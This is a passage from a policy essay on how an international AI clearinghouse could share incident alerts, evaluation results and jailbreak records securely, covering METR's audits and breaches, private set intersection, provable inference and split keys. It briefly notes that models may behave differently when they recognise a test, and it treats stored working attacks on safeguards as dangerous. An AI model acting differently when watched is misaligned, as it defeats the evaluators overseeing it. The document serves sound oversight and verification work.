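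Anthropic's right to redact made METR's conclusions harder for readers to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose that redactions had affected its evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. But much of the missing evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice among them.

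Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on this kind of trust. She argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for auditors to simply check companies' claims, since there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. Those methods will improve slowly if experts base their judgements on evidence that other researchers cannot see. Her objection is stronger between rival countries, because a Chinese official reading an American evaluator's verdict on an American company, with the main evidence removed, would have little reason to be reassured.

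Evaluators who work on a company's premises also depend on that company. It supplies their computers, decides which files they can open, and could learn from their searches what worries them, and they need it to invite them back. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with the companies influenced the process. A clearinghouse with the right to send evaluators would depend less on goodwill, but it would need many staff. Placing six people at each of six companies would occupy 36 of its 40 employees.

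Working on site mainly protects the evaluator's own network, which is also a target. In March 2026 a thief stole a key that gave METR access to publicly available models and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. According to METR (2026), a researcher had kept the key on a personal server whose login check had failed unnoticed. In May, hackers who may have wanted access to advanced models probed METR's systems, sent deceptive messages to staff and used AI agents to look for weaknesses. METR learned of the campaign from a tip.

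During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a database through a public website. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but it included some output from non-public models. An outside researcher found the fault and reported it. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had obtained any non-public data. METR came close to losing a developer's secrets despite its strict rules and competent staff. If its evaluators had worked only on that developer's machines, the database would not have contained those secrets.

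### Comparing lists without pooling them

Two laboratories sometimes need to know only whether they have seen the same attack. A technique called private set intersection lets them find out without showing each other their lists of attacks. Suppose Laboratory A has recorded attacks P, Q and R, and Laboratory B has recorded Q and S. They agree on a public rule that turns each attack into a number. Each laboratory also picks a secret number, 3 for A and 5 for B.

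Laboratory A raises each of its numbers to the power of 3 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. It sends the results to B, which raises them to the power of 5, again keeps the remainders, and returns them in the same order. They then do the same with B's list, but B applies its secret power of 5 first.

| Laboratory | Attack | Public number | After the owner's secret step | After both secret steps |
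|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | P | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| A | Q | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| A | R | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| B | Q | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| B | S | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Raising a number to the power of 3 and then 5 gives the same result as raising it to the power of 5 and then 3, so attack Q ends up as 12 on both lists. No other final numbers match. The laboratories compare the last column and learn that they share Q. Laboratory A also learns that B has one other attack, but not what it is.

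With numbers this small, anyone could work out the secrets by trying every possibility. Real systems use numbers with dozens or hundreds of digits, which makes this infeasible. The technique is mature, and Google's Chrome browser uses a related one to check whether a password appears in a collection of stolen passwords without revealing the password to Google.

This method removes the central file that a hacker or an insider could steal, but a dishonest laboratory can still enter attacks it has never seen and learn from any match that its rival has recorded them. Limiting the number of entries would slow this down. The matching also has to be exact, and attackers can reword a jailbreak in thousands of ways, so the laboratories would have to agree on how to describe each type of attack. The biggest drawback is that the method finds only attacks that both sides already know. If only one laboratory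 has seen an attack, the others get no warning, although they are the ones who need it.

Secure hardware can handle a wider range of tasks. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell processors that keep a program's data encrypted in memory and issue a signed statement of which program is running. Several laboratories could inspect a program, send it encrypted reports and receive only the answer, such as "three of you have the same fault". Even the computer's operators are not supposed to see the reports. But in October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost under $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machine, which the manufacturers do not promise to protect against. A clearinghouse's host state could get such access if it ignored the inviolability of the premises. Chinese laboratories would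 also have to trust American chips, and they may be reluctant because the CIA secretly owned a Swiss encryption company and read its customers' messages.

Cryptographic proofs need no trusted chip. They let one party prove to another that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret data used in it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves a particular model produced a particular answer. The developer publishes a short code that commits it to one set of weights. Each later proof shows that the answer came from those weights, which remain secret. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

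FlashProve works on a model with 400 billion parameters, but it is slow. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that it handles about 110 tokens (fragments of words) a second on one graphics processor. It needs roughly 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model normally. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds.

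That would be impractical for a chatbot with a billion users but practical for a safety test. A test with 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each has 10 million tokens, which one processor could prove in about 25 hours. Tests in which an AI agent works for many hours would take far more processor time. People also still need to check the code, because the team wrote formal proofs about the protocol but does not promise that its paper, those proofs and the running program match.

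A proof of this kind would stop a company from passing off a weaker, safer model as the one it plans to release. It would not reveal a second model that the company had never mentioned, or show that the questions were good. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the United States and China should build verification tools before they trust each other, but warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American, Chinese and other researchers, reviews several approaches and finds that they vary in maturity. A clearinghouse that opened next year could use private set intersection immediately and proofs for small tests, but would still need people to read most reports.

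### Splitting the key

Some files have to be readable at some point, but the clearinghouse can ensure that no one can open them alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. The key to an encrypted file can be the height at which a parabola crosses a vertical line. Each of five keyholders gets a different point on the parabola. Any three points determine the parabola, so three keyholders can find the key together. Two points are consistent with every possible height, so two keyholders learn nothing about the key.

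Suppose each of the five keyholders has an independent 10 per cent chance of being compromised. The chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 per cent, since there are ten ways to choose three people from five. Adding the chances for four and five gives about 0.86 per cent, less than a tenth of the 10 per cent risk with a single keyholder.

This protection weakens or disappears if blocs of states appoint the keyholders. If one bloc names three of the five and they act together, the risk goes back to 10 per cent, because that bloc alone can open the file. If two blocs name two each and a neutral state names one, any two of these three parties can open it. With a 10 per cent chance for each party, the risk is about 2.8 per cent, more than three times the figure for independent keyholders. In a crisis, the chance that a government instructs its appointees is much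 higher than 10 per cent. Five unconnected bodies, such as a court, a university and a standards organisation in different countries, should therefore appoint one keyholder each. Even then, the keyholders may face the same home-state pressure as the staff.

Splitting the key also lets keyholders block its use. If three of the five refuse, the remaining two can't send out a warning that needs the key. The table uses an assumed 10 per cent chance that each keyholder is compromised and a separate 10 per cent chance that each refuses or can't be reached.

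| Keyholders needed | Chance that compromised keyholders can open the file | Chance that missing keyholders block a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |

The risk of blocking is probably higher than the table suggests, because refusing is easier to excuse than leaking. A keyholder can ask for another day to study the evidence. If an incident embarrasses a state that has named two keyholders, and both refuse, one more refusal blocks the warning. If each of the other three has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the warning fails 27 per cent of the time.

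Accidents can have the same effect. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members include many leading experts on encryption, could not read the result of its election because all three trustees had to use their parts of the key and one had lost his. The association held the vote again and decided that two of the three would be enough in future.

The clearinghouse should keep the power to warn separate from the power to open files. The duty officer could send a brief alert alone, but three keyholders would have to approve the release of a full technical report. This would make false alerts easier to send, but the clearinghouse could correct one within hours, whereas nobody can take back a released jailbreak. Requiring three keyholders does not protect a file after they have opened it, since an analyst who is allowed to read a report can also photograph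 it.

### Rules for sites, terms, money and breaches

A clearinghouse can store its encrypted files in one country and the keys in another, so that neither host can read the files by seizing what is on its territory. Estonia has the best-known arrangement for keeping government data abroad. Under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, it keeps copies of important state databases there in a "data embassy", a space in a data centre that Luxembourg's authorities may not enter without Estonia's consent. Estonia wanted its government to keep working even if it lost control of its territory, a serious possibility for a neighbour of Russia.

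For a clearinghouse, a data embassy would provide a legal defence against a search and a backup if the host turned hostile. It would not stop remote hacking, and a second copy gives hackers a second target. Luxembourg could presumably still cut a data embassy's electricity. Splitting files and keys between two countries lets either one stop the work, so protecting against spying again reduces protection against obstruction. SWIFT got better protection from American subpoenas by moving its European data to Switzerland, because its American centre no longer received the messages.

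A fixed single term protects a director from having to court large members for re-election. The president of the European Central Bank serves one term of eight years, and judges of the International Criminal Court normally serve one term of nine. A director with a single seven-year term could publish an awkward alert in the sixth year without worrying about reappointment. Members could still offer the director a good job afterwards or try to dismiss them early, as the United States did with José Bustani at the OPCW. Bustani won his case only after his successor had taken over, so the statute should let a director appeal to a tribunal before leaving office. It should also require a large majority for dismissal. The drawback of a single term is that even a very good director must leave when it ends.

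Spreading the funding weakens threats to withhold it. If no member paid more than 10 per cent of the budget, a reserve of half a year's spending could replace a departing member's contribution for five years. If the departing member had paid 22 per cent, the same reserve would last a little over two years. But a 10 per cent cap requires at least ten payers, and each will expect a seat on the board and probably access to alerts, which increases the number of places from which alerts can leak. Foundations could pay part of the budget without receiving any files, though they have interests too, and some get their money from AI companies' founders or investors.

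The least burdensome of these rules is a duty to disclose breaches. In January 2022, the International Committee of the Red Cross discovered that hackers had reached the personal data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people, including people separated from their families by war. It announced the attack the next day. METR told the affected AI company about its stolen key but did not publish its account of the March and May incidents until late August, after showing a draft to several companies and making minor changes to the wording. That delay seems acceptable for thefts that exposed no confidential data, but a clearinghouse should not be able to set its own disclosure timetable when contributors' secrets may have been stolen.

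The clearinghouse's rules could require it to tell affected contributors about a breach within 72 hours and all members within a month, and an outside auditor could check the logs. If early notice would warn the intruders, the clearinghouse could ask the auditor for a short delay, but the director, who has the most to lose from the news, should not decide alone. Disclosure also hurts the clearinghouse politically, because a government that wants to leave will quote the announcement, and the clearinghouse will look less safe than a rival that hides its breaches.

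### What the clearinghouse should refuse to collect

The designs suit different kinds of content.

| Content | Where the sensitive part should stay | What the clearinghouse should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | With the company, except for details that others need to repair a fault | The type and time, plus technical notes for 30 days |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | On the developer's premises until release | The evaluators' conclusion and a proof of which model they tested |
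| Working attacks on safeguards | On machines with no internet connection, until developers have fixed their models | A fingerprint for later matching |
| Details of a company's defences | With the company | Nothing |
| Model weights and passwords for unreleased models | With the company | Nothing |

Model weights fail every test. Deleting them doesn't help if a thief copies them on the first day, and splitting the key protects them only until somebody needs to run the model. They would also need RAND's highest security level. Passwords belong in the same category because they let a thief use a model without having its weights, and METR's attackers seem to have wanted that kind of access.

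Whether the clearinghouse should collect details of a company's defences is a closer decision, because other companies could learn a lot from them. But the details stay useful to a thief for a long time, and a proof or fingerprint can't convey what other companies need to learn. The clearinghouse could instead send evaluators to test whether a defence works and invite the company to publish only the general method. This gives up some safety benefit, and a small group of companies that trust one another may do better by exchanging the details directly.

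The clearinghouse should keep a working attack only while a fix is pending. If a company runs the model on its own servers, the clearinghouse can delete the attack once the company has fixed the model. An attack on an open-weight model never expires, so the clearinghouse should pass it to the developer to use in training its next model, and then delete it. Researchers who want a permanent library of attacks will dislike this, but such a library would be worth stealing for years.

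The archive would hold only short alerts, evaluators' conclusions, fingerprints and a few weeks of technical notes. With so few documents, staff could not easily show that their conclusions were right. They would depend on the reputation of the evaluators who had seen the evidence, and Carnegie and Carson's warning about bare conclusions would apply to the clearinghouse as well as to governments. The clearinghouse could reduce the problem by sending evaluators from different countries to the same laboratory and publishing any disagreement between them. That would require American and Chinese companies to admit evaluators from the other country, which neither government has shown any sign of allowing.

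### Doing without an intermediary

If the clearinghouse must hold so little and follow so many rules, the United States and China might reasonably prefer to talk directly. They would avoid capture and host-state pressure, and a thief would have to break into government networks, which both countries spend far more to protect than any secretariat could.

With a direct channel, each government would still rely on the other for the facts, and could misuse a detailed warning with no third party to notice. Both would also still face the disclosure dilemma of how much to reveal.

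Even friendly governments find it difficult to share intelligence. According to a 2025 essay published by the American think tank CSIS, allies sometimes fear that Washington is using intelligence to manipulate their decisions, and American officials often mark documents as closed to all foreigners by default, even when no sensitive source is at risk. If these problems obstruct exchanges with close allies, they will obstruct a channel to Beijing much more, and Chinese officials have secrecy rules of their own.

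An intermediary can sometimes help by seeing evidence that neither side would show the other. Suppose the United States warns China that a Chinese open-weight model is helping criminals build malicious software, and American agencies learned this by reading the criminals' messages. Washington could send the claim over a hotline, but not the messages. An evaluator accepted by both governments could read the messages in Washington, test the model and tell Beijing that the warning was sound. This would require only a few trusted people and an agreement to admit them, not a clearinghouse. The two governments could try it on one incident, with evaluators from a third country, before deciding whether to build an organisation around it.
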